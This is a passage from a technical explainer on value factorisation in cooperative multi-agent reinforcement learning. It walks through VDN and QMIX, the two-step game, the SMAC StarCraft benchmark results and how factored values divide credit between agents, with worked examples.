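- In Fetch, the players collect items on one side of the map and bring them back to the other. A pick-up earns the team 3 points and a drop-off 5. The next item appears only after a drop-off, so the players do best by alternating, with one arriving at the pick-up point as the other gets home.
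- In Switch, the players start at opposite ends of the map and each must reach a goal at the other end, which earns a point. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out.
- In Checkers, the map contains apples and lemons. The first player earns the team 10 points for an apple and loses 10 for a lemon, while the second earns or loses only 1. The second player should therefore eat the lemons that block the way and leave the apples to the first.

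Fetch and Switch each had three versions, with an open map, one corridor or two corridors, and Checkers brought the total to seven tasks. Sunehag and colleagues trained nine architectures on every task, with ten random seeds for each and 50,000 episodes per run. One architecture consisted of independent learners. Another was a fully centralised learner that scored all 64 joint actions. A third was also centralised but summed a separate value for each player. The rest were versions of VDN with different combinations of shared weights, role labels and information channels between the players' networks.

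Every version of VDN did much better on average than the independent learners and the centralised learner that scored joint actions. The centralised learner with a sum performed in between. Both centralised learners had both players' observations and differed mainly in how they represented the value, so splitting the value helped even with only 64 joint actions.

Plain VDN did not eliminate the lazy agent problem, however. In Fetch with one corridor, one player still tended to leave the work to the other. Weight sharing fixed this by having both players use the same network, so whatever one learned about fetching was immediately available to the other.

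But players with identical networks behave identically whenever their histories are the same, which is a problem when they need to act differently. Two such players who meet head-on in a corridor may both back out and then both return. The remedy is a role label, an extra input that tells the network which player it is controlling. With shared weights and role labels, VDN learned one-corridor Fetch perfectly and did better on Switch than with shared weights alone. Sharing weights was also a handicap in Checkers, where the same apple is worth ten times as much to one player as to the other.

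Information channels generally made learning harder, since each network had more inputs to process, but they were very useful in Checkers. They worked better when the players exchanged information before the recurrent layer than after it. Players with these channels also need to communicate during execution, so they no longer act on their own histories alone.

To see how VDN had divided the value, Sunehag and colleagues also plotted both players' utilities over an episode of Fetch, using a version with shared weights. When player 2 was about to drop off an item, its utility rose sharply and player 1's did not. In general, each player's utility predicted that player's own pick-ups and drop-offs, although the reward signal never indicated which player was responsible. A likely explanation is that player 1 often cannot see player 2 approach the drop-off point, so only player 2's network can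 predict the reward.

The plot covers one game with two players, but it shows that a sum can recover a sensible division from the total. All seven tasks were well suited to this because every point comes from something one player does, such as dropping off an item, reaching a goal or eating a piece of fruit. The reward therefore separates by player, and the players affect each other only by blocking the way, clearing it or changing what is left to collect. The experiments don't test a reward that depends on a combination of actions, like the door that opens only if both agents push. Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams and nonlinear ways of combining the utilities to future work.

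### The two-step game

In the full journal paper on QMIX, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) constructed a small game with a reward of this combined kind. At the first step, agent 1 chooses whether the agents will next play a safe game or a risky one, and agent 2's action has no effect. The safe game gives the team a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. In the risky game, each agent chooses between actions $x$ and $y$. The team receives 8 if both play $y$, 1 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. The best plan is for agent 1 to choose the risky game and for both agents to play $y$.

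Rashid and colleagues trained VDN on the risky game for 5,000 episodes in which both agents always acted at random, so the data covered all the joint actions about equally. Both agents also saw the full state, so they weren't missing any information. Any lasting error therefore had to come from the limits on what a sum can represent.

A sum has to give agent 1's switch from $x$ to $y$ the same value whatever agent 2 does. In reality, the switch adds 1 if agent 2 plays $x$ and 7 if agent 2 plays $y$. With equal data on all four cells, the sum with the smallest squared error uses the average, 4. The mean payoff is 2.5, so each agent's $y$ adds 2 to that mean and each $x$ takes 2 away. Two $y$s give 6.5 instead of 8. The values that VDN learned were close to this:

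| Actions in the risky game | Payoff | Best-fitting sum | Learned by VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, $x$ | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 |
| $x$, $y$ | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| $y$, $x$ | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| $y$, $y$ | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 |

For the safe game, VDN correctly learned values of about 7, since a constant is easy to write as a sum. At the first step, its values were 6.94 for the safe game and about 6.35 for the risky game, both slightly reduced by the discount factor of 0.99. Agent 1 therefore chose the safe game, and the team earned 7. QMIX learned the correct values and earned 8.

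VDN chooses the right joint action within the risky game. Both agents have a higher utility for $y$, so a team that started there would play $y$ twice and collect the 8. The mistake happens one step earlier, where the target contains the maximum of $Q_{tot}$ in the risky game. VDN estimates this maximum as 6.5 instead of 8, and agent 1 compares it with an accurate 7. IGM guarantees that the agents' separate choices maximize $Q_{tot}$, but not that the maximum is accurate. In a single-step task only the ranking of actions matters, but in a longer task the size of the maximum also determines which situations the team tries to reach.

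The mistake lowers the team's payoff only if the safe game's payoff is between 6.5 and 8. If it were 6, VDN would undervalue the risky game but still choose it. VDN makes similar errors with other payoffs. Rashid and colleagues also trained VDN and QMIX on randomly generated one-step games with two to four agents and two to four actions each. The best joint action always had a payoff of 10, and the other payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. QMIX's estimates of the maximum were significantly more accurate than VDN's. This is unsurprising for the larger games, because four agents with four actions each have 256 joint actions, while a sum of their utilities has only 13 numbers that can vary independently.

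The agents also acted entirely at random in these random games, so the result may not fully carry over to ordinary training. As exploration falls, more of the data in the risky game comes from both agents playing $y$, and the best-fitting sum becomes more accurate for that pair of actions. With epsilon-greedy exploration at $\epsilon = 0.5$, each agent plays $y$ 75% of the time, and the best-fitting sum gives two $y$s a value of about 7.6, which makes the risky game look better than the safe one. The risky game starts to look better once $\epsilon$ drops below roughly 0.8, provided the replay buffer no longer holds much of the older, more random data.

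## Monotonic mixing: QMIX

VDN's sum is only one of the monotonic functions that satisfy IGM. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the sum with a more flexible neural network that is always monotonic, and the function this network computes depends on the true state.

### Why monotonic mixing satisfies IGM

Let $f_s$ be the mixing function in state $s$, so that $Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n)$. Start from any joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and let $\bar{a}_i$ be the action with agent $i$'s highest utility. Switch agent 1 from $a_1$ to $\bar{a}_1$ and leave the others alone. The first input to $f_s$ rises or stays the same, and the other inputs do not change, so $Q_{tot}$ cannot fall. Then do the same for agent 2, and so on through the team:

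$$f_s\big(Q_1(a_1), Q_2(a_2), \dots, Q_n(a_n)\big) \leq f_s\big(Q_1(\bar{a}_1), Q_2(a_2), \dots, Q_n(a_n)\big) \leq \dots \leq f_s\big(Q_1(\bar{a}_1), \dots, Q_n(\bar{a}_n)\big)$$

The last term is the value of the greedy joint action. Since the starting point was arbitrary, no joint action has a higher $Q_{tot}$.

The condition $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \geq 0$ allows the derivative to be zero, so some of these steps may leave $Q_{tot}$ unchanged, and other joint actions can tie with the greedy one. Rashid and colleagues state their theorem as an equality between the two sets of best actions, but they prove only the subset reading of IGM. In the extreme case, $f_s$ is constant and every joint action is a maximizer, whatever the utilities are. If $f_s$ rises strictly with every utility, joint actions tie for the maximum only when an agent's own best actions are tied.

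### Agent networks, mixing network and hypernetworks

QMIX's agent networks resemble VDN's. In the StarCraft experiments, each one has a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer with 64 units and an output layer with one utility per action. Its inputs are the current observation and the agent's previous action, which the network could not otherwise determine because exploration sometimes replaces the greedy action with a random one. All agents share one set of weights and have role labels.

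The mixing network takes the utilities of the $n$ chosen actions, written as a row vector $\mathbf{q}$, and passes them through one hidden layer of 32 units:

$$Q_{tot} = \text{ELU}(\mathbf{q}\, W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

$W_1$ is an $n \times 32$ matrix and $W_2$ a column of 32 numbers. ELU, the exponential linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number $z$ into $e^z - 1$, which lies between −1 and 0. No weight in $W_1$ or $W_2$ may be negative. If $z_j$ is the input to hidden unit $j$, the effect of one utility on the output is

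$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{32} (W_1)_{ij}\; \text{ELU}'(z_j)\; (W_2)_j$$

Every factor in this sum is zero or positive, so the derivative is too. The biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ can take either sign because they shift the curve without reversing its direction.

The weights and biases come from hypernetworks, which are networks that output the parameters of another network. Each hypernetwork takes the state $s$ as input. The two that produce $W_1$ and $W_2$ each have a hidden layer of 64 units. Taking the absolute value of their outputs keeps the weights non-negative. A single linear layer produces $b_1$, and a small network with one hidden layer produces $b_2$. The 2018 version used a single linear layer for the weights as well. For a team of five, the hypernetworks output 225 numbers at every time step. The mixing network has no other parameters, so training changes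 it only by changing the hypernetworks.

QMIX feeds the state to hypernetworks, which produce the mixing network's weights. If the state were instead an input to the mixing network alongside the utilities, the non-negative weights would apply to it too, and $Q_{tot}$ could never fall when a number in the state rises. If one of those numbers were an enemy's health, a healthier enemy could never lower $Q_{tot}$. The hypernetworks' own weights can have either sign, so $Q_{tot}$ can rise or fall as a number in the state rises. The hypernetworks also let the state change how much each utility counts, so a healer's utility might have a larger weight when its teammates are hurt.

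Rashid and colleagues chose ELU over the more common ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. A ReLU unit with a negative input has a derivative of zero, so it passes no correction back. In an ordinary network, weights of both signs usually leave some units active. With non-negative weights, when all the utilities are negative, their weighted sum is too, and only a positive bias can make a hidden unit active. If all the units were at zero, no agent network would receive any correction. ELU's derivative for a negative input $z$ is $e^z$, which can be small but is never zero.

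*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies the same mixing network, with hypernetworks and absolute values, to teams of agents built on language models.

### Training

QMIX trains all these networks together on the squared temporal-difference error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \big(y - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q^{-}_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', s', \bar{\mathbf{a}}')$$

The minus sign marks the target networks, which include older copies of the hypernetworks as well as of the agent networks. In outline, the algorithm is:

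```
repeat
    play one episode
        (each agent: random action with probability ε,
         otherwise its highest-utility action)
    add the episode to the replay buffer
    draw 32 episodes from the buffer
    for each time step in these episodes
        q      = utilities of the actions taken
        Q_tot  = mix(q, hypernetworks(s))
        q'     = highest target utilities at the next step
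        y      = r + γ · mix(q', target hypernetworks(s'))
                 (y = r if the episode ended)
        loss   = loss + (y − Q_tot)²
    take one gradient step on agent networks and hypernetworks
    every 200 episodes, refresh the target networks
```

In the 2020 experiments, the buffer held the latest 5,000 episodes, and $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 time steps. They also used double Q-learning, in which the current networks choose the next actions and the target networks evaluate them. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates.

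Agents that train over a limited communication link can send their utilities to a central mixing network and receive gradients in return, which takes far less bandwidth than sharing their full observations.

### A forward pass by hand

A mixing network with just two hidden units can reproduce the payoffs of the risky game from the previous section almost exactly. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from a trained network. Both agents have a utility of 0 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, and the hypernetworks have produced

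$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = (0,\ -15), \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = 1$$

When both agents play $y$, the first hidden unit receives $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$ and the second receives $10 + 10 - 15 = 5$. ELU leaves both unchanged, so $Q_{tot} = 2 + 5 + 1 = 8$. When only agent 1 plays $y$, the inputs are 1 and −5. ELU turns the −5 into about −0.993, so $Q_{tot}$ is about 1.007.

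| Actions | Inputs to hidden units | After ELU | $Q_{tot}$ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, $x$ | 0, −15 | 0, −1.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| $x$, $y$ or $y$, $x$ | 1, −5 | 1, −0.993 | 1.007 | 1 |
| $y$, $y$ | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 8.000 | 8 |

The first hidden unit computes a plain sum. The second stays almost flat until both agents play $y$, and then adds the extra 6 that no sum could represent. It can do this only because its bias is negative.

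### What QMIX can represent

Because QMIX's mixing function is monotonic, raising one agent's utility never lowers the team's value. Two of an agent's actions may therefore tie for some choices by its teammates at the same time step and differ for others, but their order cannot reverse. When the correct values do reverse the order, as in the non-monotonic payoff tables that later methods try to handle, QMIX can only approximate them. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) examines a version of QMIX without the constraint on the weights. This version can fit such tables but no longer guarantees IGM by design.

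The monotonicity restriction applies only within a single time step. Suppose two soldiers can each shoot at one of two enemies, and a kill requires both to hit the same one. With no other information, the better target for each soldier depends on the other's choice, so the values are not monotonic. But if a soldier saw its teammate's last shot, that shot is in its history, so its utility can favour the same enemy. A shared rule such as "shoot the weaker enemy" also works if both can see which one is weaker.

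Rashid and colleagues claim that a wide enough mixing network can approximate any monotonic function, citing Dugas, Bengio and colleagues (2009), *Incorporating Functional Knowledge in Neural Networks*. This claim is too strong for the network they used. Dugas and colleagues designed a special class of networks to approximate functions that are non-decreasing in two arguments and convex in one of them. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, prove that non-negative weights combined with a convex activation function such as ELU make the mixing network convex. This means its slope can never decrease along any straight line through the space of utilities. Convexity is useful to Bui and colleagues because it also makes their training objective convex, but it prevents the network from approximating many monotonic functions.

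With a single hidden layer, the mixing network is even more limited. Raising B's utility moves each hidden unit up the ELU curve or leaves it in place, and the curve never becomes less steep as it rises. Raising A's utility by a fixed amount must therefore add at least as much to $Q_{tot}$ when B's utility is high as when it is low. The risky game satisfies this constraint, since A's switch to $y$ is worth more if B plays $y$ too. The buzzer game violates it, since one press is enough and A's press adds nothing if B also presses. QMIX's standard mixing network therefore cannot represent the buzzer game's reward, however many hidden units the network has, even though the reward is monotonic.

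When the data cover all four cells of the payoff table equally, QMIX's best fit to the buzzer game is the same as VDN's: 0.25 if nobody presses, 0.75 if one agent does and 1.25 if both do. The agents still press and collect their point, but the target for an earlier step would be based on 1.25 instead of 1. A mixing network whose activation function levels off for large inputs, such as tanh, would fit this table closely.

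### Results on small games

In the two-step game, QMIX learned a value of 8.00 for the best cell of the risky game, compared with 6.51 for VDN. At the first step, its values were 7.92 for the risky game and 6.93 for the safe game, both within 0.01 of the correct discounted values.

The supplement to the 2018 paper gives the values learned by three altered versions. One learns fixed mixing weights and biases that don't depend on the state. Another has no hidden layer, so it computes a weighted sum with weights that depend on the state. The last is VDN with an extra term computed from the state. Rashid and colleagues obtained these values for the risky game:

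| Method | $x$, $x$ | $x$, $y$ | $y$, $x$ | $y$, $y$ | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | |
| QMIX | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 8 |
| QMIX without the state | 0.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 8.02 | 8 |
| QMIX with linear mixing | −1.39 | 2.57 | 2.67 | 6.58 | 7 |
| VDN plus a state term | −1.21 | 2.73 | 2.46 | 6.40 | 7 |

In this game, the mixing network needs a hidden layer but not the state, which both agents already observe. The other two versions have no hidden layer, so they compute a weighted or shifted sum within each state and make the same error as VDN. Independent Q-learning also earned 7. Each of its agents learned a value of about 4.5 for $y$, the average of 1 and 8, so the risky game looked even worse.

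QMIX also estimated the maximum more accurately than VDN in the randomly generated one-step games, for which Rashid and colleagues drew ten payoff tables of each size. Most of these tables are not monotonic. With two agents and two actions, a random table is monotonic only if its lowest payoff is diagonally opposite its highest, which happens a third of the time, and the share is much smaller in larger games. QMIX's advantage here therefore comes mostly from better approximating tables that it cannot represent exactly.

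### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Rashid and colleagues (2018) ran the first large tests of QMIX in StarCraft II, using six battles between identical armies and repeating each experiment 20 times. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) then turned such battles into a public benchmark and introduced PyMARL, a library of training code. The benchmark was meant to make methods easier to compare by replacing the one-off toy problems that most papers in the field had been using.

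SMAC tests only the control of units in StarCraft combat, against the game's scripted AI, and leaves out the economic side of the game. An agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit within a range of nine, along with the last actions of the allies it can see. It cannot tell a teammate outside this range from a dead one. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a range of six, and healers heal allies instead of attacking. The maximum number of actions available to an agent ranges from 7 to 70, depending on the battle. During training, the algorithm also has access to the global state, which includes information on every unit on the map.

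The team earns reward for damage dealt and enemies killed, plus a bonus for winning. The benchmark's main measure is the win rate, and running out of time counts as a loss. Good play requires techniques that human players also practise. In focus fire, several units shoot the same enemy until it dies, ideally using no more shots than needed. In kiting, a long-range unit retreats from a slower or shorter-range enemy and shoots as it goes.

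The 14 scenarios have between 2 and 27 agents. In some the armies are equal, and in others the enemy has extra units. A few depend on a specific trick. In corridor, for example, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and have to block a narrow passage so that the enemy cannot surround them.

For the 2020 journal paper, Rashid and colleagues trained each method five times per scenario. Every 10,000 time steps, they paused training and played 32 test episodes without exploration. The table gives the median win rate, in percent, at the best test point in the last 250,000 steps. The heuristic in the last column can see the entire map and sends the whole team to attack the closest enemy, then the next one.

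| Scenario | Team against enemy | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers v. 1 Spine Crawler | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots v. the same | 75 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v. the same | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v. the same | 21 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines v. 11 | 34 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
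| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi v. 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings v. the same | 99 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines v. 6 | 49 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers v. 5 Zealots | 45 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v. 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks v. 8 Zealots | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines v. 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
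| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines v. 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor | 6 Zealots v. 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

QMIX's win rate averages 65% over the 14 scenarios, against 53% for VDN and 31% for independent Q-learning. It also beat COMA, a policy-gradient method with a central value function, on every scenario. But nearly all of its lead over VDN comes from MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg. On the other eleven scenarios the two methods are close, and VDN is slightly ahead on two. Over 32 test battles, a team with a true win rate of 90% can easily score five points higher or lower, so small gaps mean little. No method won more than 3% of the time on corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Rashid and colleagues suspected that random exploration rarely found the tactics needed there.

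These results reflect the methods as their developers ran them in 2020. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a revised benchmark, named both QMIX and the policy-gradient method MAPPO as state of the art on SMAC.

### Where the advantage came from

Unlike VDN, QMIX uses the state and can mix the utilities nonlinearly. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues concluded that battles with several unit types required both. On 3s5z, VDN with a state term and QMIX with linear mixing both did worse than full QMIX. In the battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots, QMIX's Zealots blocked the enemy Zealots while its Stalkers fired from a safe distance, whereas VDN's units ran to the left and then attacked without regard to position.

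However, the linear version in that experiment had no hidden layer, so it had fewer layers than QMIX as well as no nonlinearity. In the journal paper, Rashid and colleagues separated the two changes on 3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2, which they chose because QMIX had a large lead over VDN on those maps. They added a version with both layers of weights but no ELU between them. Two consecutive linear layers still compute a linear function, so this version can represent the same values as the single-layer one. Yet it clearly outperformed the single-layer version and did about as well as full QMIX, though slightly worse on 2c_vs_64zg.

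The extra layer therefore helped mainly by making the weights easier to learn. A separate regression test supports this explanation. Rashid and colleagues generated ten random states with fixed random utilities for four agents and trained only the mixing network to match random targets. Both two-layer versions reduced the error faster than the single layer.

When plotted, the mixing functions that QMIX learned on the SMAC map 3s5z were close to straight lines throughout. Those it learned on 2c_vs_64zg were nearly linear at almost every step and curved visibly only towards the end of the 53-step episode. Replacing ELU with tanh made the functions more strongly curved but sped up learning only slightly, if at all. So although QMIX needs its nonlinearity to solve the two-step game, its win rates on SMAC are weak evidence that representing a larger class of value functions helps in practice.

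The evidence that QMIX needs the state is mixed. Adding a state term to VDN improved it, though not to QMIX's level. A version of QMIX with fixed weights, in which only the final bias depended on the state, beat VDN with a state term on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2 but did very poorly on 3s5z. The poor result surprised Rashid and colleagues, because fixed weights can represent everything that VDN with a state term can. They concluded that the mixing weights need to depend on the state. Marchesini and colleagues later found that QMIX lost little when random numbers replaced the state, which makes that conclusion less certain.

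Network size explains part of the gap between QMIX and VDN. QMIX has more parameters during training, so Rashid and colleagues also tested VDN with wider or deeper agent networks. An additional layer helped considerably on MMM2, but VDN still performed worse than QMIX, even though its agents now had larger networks than QMIX's.

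## How the factored value divides credit between agents

VDN and QMIX give no agent a reward of its own, so an agent's credit is the utility it has learned once $Q_{tot}$ fits the team's target. Sunehag and colleagues therefore describe VDN's utilities as "learned implicitly". *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classes both methods as implicit credit assignment and notes that their performance depends heavily on the form of the decomposition.

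### How one error reaches each agent

Let $\delta = y - Q_{tot}$ be the team's temporal-difference error at one step. Training treats the target $y$ as fixed, so the squared error changes with agent $i$'s utility at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Q_i}\,(y - Q_{tot})^2 = -2\,\delta\,\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes the utility in proportion to the team error times the derivative of $Q_{tot}$ with respect to that utility.

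In VDN this derivative is 1 for every agent, so a single experience gives every agent the same credit. Differences in credit emerge only from fitting many experiences in which the agents do different things.

In QMIX the derivative is a non-negative weight that depends on the state and the utilities. In the previous section's small mixing network, it is 1 for each agent when both play $x$ and 11 when both play $y$, because the second hidden unit then responds fully. The same error therefore produces an update to the utilities eleven times as large when both play $y$. The weights can also differ between agents. If a healer had a weight of 2 and a marine a weight of 0.5, an error of 1.4 would change their utilities in proportion to 2.8 and 0.7.

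Because no weight in QMIX is negative, a single experience never raises one agent's utility while lowering another's. Suppose the healer does its job well while the marine walks into enemy fire, and the result is worse than expected. QMIX lowers both utilities, and the healer's utility recovers only through other experiences in which the marine behaves sensibly.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFER*, worked out which individual rewards $r_i$ would produce the same gradients for the agent networks. They are the rewards that satisfy

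$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(h'_i, a'_i) - Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \delta\,\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}$$

with the next-step utility taken from the target network. In the VDN training step worked out earlier, the team reward was 1, the error 1.4, the current utilities 2 and 3, and the next ones 3.5 and 2.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the implied rewards are 0.25 for the first agent and 2.15 for the second. They add up to 2.4, although the team earned only 1. The excess is the team error, which now counts once for each agent, and it vanishes once $Q_{tot}$ fits its target. The implied rewards therefore depend on how far training has got as well as on what the agents did.

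Hu and colleagues use these rewards to choose which agents' experiences to replay, favoring those with large individual errors. Their example is the StarCraft battle MMM2, in which one healer fights alongside nine attackers. Under VDN, this method would not single out the healer within a given step, because all agents have the same error. QMIX and QPLEX can give the agents different errors, and Hu and colleagues report faster learning when they add their method to them.

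*QLLM* (2025) writes $Q_{tot}$ itself as a weighted sum of utilities plus a state term, with the derivative as each agent's weight. It justifies this form with a Taylor expansion and claims that it soundly approximates any mixing function that satisfies IGM. But such an expansion is reliable only near the point around which it is taken. In the hand-built network, the derivative ranges from 1 to 11 within one state, and QMIX with linear mixing failed on those same payoffs.

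### What the sum learns

For VDN, one can work out where all these corrections lead. At the best fit, changing a single utility cannot reduce the average squared error, which requires

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,y - \sum_{j \neq i} Q_j(h_j, a_j)\ \Big|\ h_i, a_i\Big]$$

Each agent's utility is the average team value left after subtracting its teammates' utilities. In the parcel example, the robot that drives in circles therefore gets a utility close to zero.

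These equations depend on each other, since every utility appears in the others' conditions. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, solved them under two assumptions. Each agent's observation must reveal the full state, and the agents in the data must have chosen their actions independently of each other, with every joint action possible. When all agents simply observe the state $s$, the solution is

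$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[y \mid s, a_i\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[y \mid s\big] + w_i(s), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(s) = 0$$

The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$. The second is a baseline, the average target over all the joint actions the team took in that state, scaled by $(n-1)/n$. The constants $w_i(s)$ can take any values that sum to zero across agents.

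The derivation takes only a few lines. Because the agents act independently, agent $i$'s action carries no information about its teammates' actions. The condition for the best fit then becomes

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid s, a_i] - \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}[Q_j \mid s]$$

Averaging both sides over $a_i$ shows that the agents' mean utilities add up to the mean target. The split between agents is arbitrary, so we can write agent $i$'s mean utility as an equal share, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid s]/n$, plus a constant $w_i(s)$. The teammates' mean utilities then add up to $\frac{n-1}{n}\mathbb{E}[y \mid s] - w_i(s)$, and substituting this sum gives the solution.

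The risky game from the VDN section gives a team reward of 0 if both agents play $x$, 1 if only one plays $y$, and 8 if both do. When both act at random, the average reward is 0.5 when an agent plays $x$ and 4.5 when it plays $y$, and the overall mean is 2.5. With the free constants at zero, the utilities are $0.5 - 1.25 = -0.75$ for $x$ and $4.5 - 1.25 = 3.25$ for $y$. Their sums are −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5, the best-fitting values given earlier.

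Independent Q-learners use the plain averages as their values. In this game they rank the actions as VDN does, because VDN's baseline shifts all of an agent's action values by the same amount. Two independent learners' values for $y$ add up to 9, which is more than the game's maximum reward, while VDN's add up to 6.5.

### Credit depends on how the teammates behaved

The averages in the formula run over the teammates' actions in the data, so an agent's credit changes when its teammates' behaviour does, even if the payoffs stay the same:

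| Teammate plays $y$ | Average payoff of $x$ | Average payoff of $y$ | Advantage of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.9 | 7.3 | 6.4 |

If agent A acts at random while B plays $y$ 90% of the time, A's utility for $y$ exceeds its utility for $x$ by 6.4, while the gap for B is only 4.0. The two agents have identical roles, and B reliably makes the right choice, but B gets less credit for $y$ because A often plays $x$, which makes B's choice of $y$ worth less to the team.

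In the risky game, $y$ is the better action whatever the teammate does. When the better action depends on what the teammate does, which action ranks first can also depend on the data. In the table with the −50 from the section on IGM, A's action $a_0$ is part of the best joint action, but it has the higher average payoff only if B plays $b_0$ more than about 89% of the time.

The independence assumption is restrictive because a replay buffer mixes data from different stages of training, even though epsilon-greedy agents explore independently at any given moment. Suppose half the buffer comes from a time when each agent played $y$ 10% of the time, and half from a time when each did so 90% of the time. Overall, an agent that plays $y$ usually has a partner that does too. The average payoffs of $y$ and $x$ then differ by 6.56, but the utilities in the best-fitting sum differ by only 4.0, because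 part of the payoff difference is due to the partner. The fit still corrects for the correlation between the agents' actions, but the simple formula no longer describes the fit. Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that a general formula without their assumptions is unlikely to exist, since it would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems that have no known closed-form solution.

### Difference rewards

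Older methods compute an agent's credit explicitly, by comparing what the team achieved with what it would have achieved if that agent had acted differently. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) gives the usual form of such a difference reward, which in the present notation is

$$D_i = Q(\mathbf{a}) - Q(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actual actions and $c_i$ for a fixed default action. With $x$ as the default, each agent in the risky game gets a credit of $8 - 1 = 7$ when both play $y$. The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so any change in that action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's payoff by the same amount. But the two credits add up to 14, more than the 8 the team earned.

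A variant, the aristocrat utility, replaces the default action with an average over the agent's own policy. COMA, the policy-gradient method that QMIX beat on SMAC, uses this comparison with a learned joint value. For an agent that chooses at random, playing $y$ earns a credit of $8 - 4.5 = 3.5$ if the teammate plays $y$ and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ if the teammate plays $x$.

If the teammate also chooses at random, these two credits average 2, which is the average payoff of $y$ minus the overall mean. Adding half the mean, 1.25, gives VDN's utility of 3.25. Under the two assumptions, a VDN utility is therefore a difference reward averaged over the teammates' behaviour, plus an equal share of the average target and a free constant. Wang, Ren and colleagues call this an implicit counterfactual credit assignment. They illustrate the equal share with a task in which every joint action earns the same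 reward. VDN gives each agent $1/n$ of that reward, while COMA gives each agent nothing. The constant makes no difference to a policy gradient, but VDN needs it because its utilities have to add up to the target.

The averaging also loses information. *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) applies the aristocrat utility to a joint value that is a weighted sum of utilities. The teammates' terms cancel, which leaves

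$$k_i(\mathbf{h})\Big[Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i) - \sum_{x} \pi_i(x \mid h_i)\, Q_i(\mathbf{h}, x)\Big]$$

where $k_i$ is agent $i$'s weight. The credit no longer depends on what the teammates did at that step. In the risky game with random play, VDN's fitted values give $y$ a credit of 2 either way, whereas the real payoffs give 3.5 or 0.5.

Difference rewards require knowing what the team would have earned if an agent had acted differently, which ordinary experience doesn't show. Sunehag and colleagues considered them impractical in some settings because they require knowledge of the system's state. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek, 2020) computes the difference directly from the reward function when it is known and trains a network to predict rewards when it isn't. Unlike COMA, this method doesn't have to learn a joint action-value. VDN needs neither a known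 reward function nor a network to predict rewards, since it uses only the rewards the team received.

### An explicit split: Shapley Q-learning

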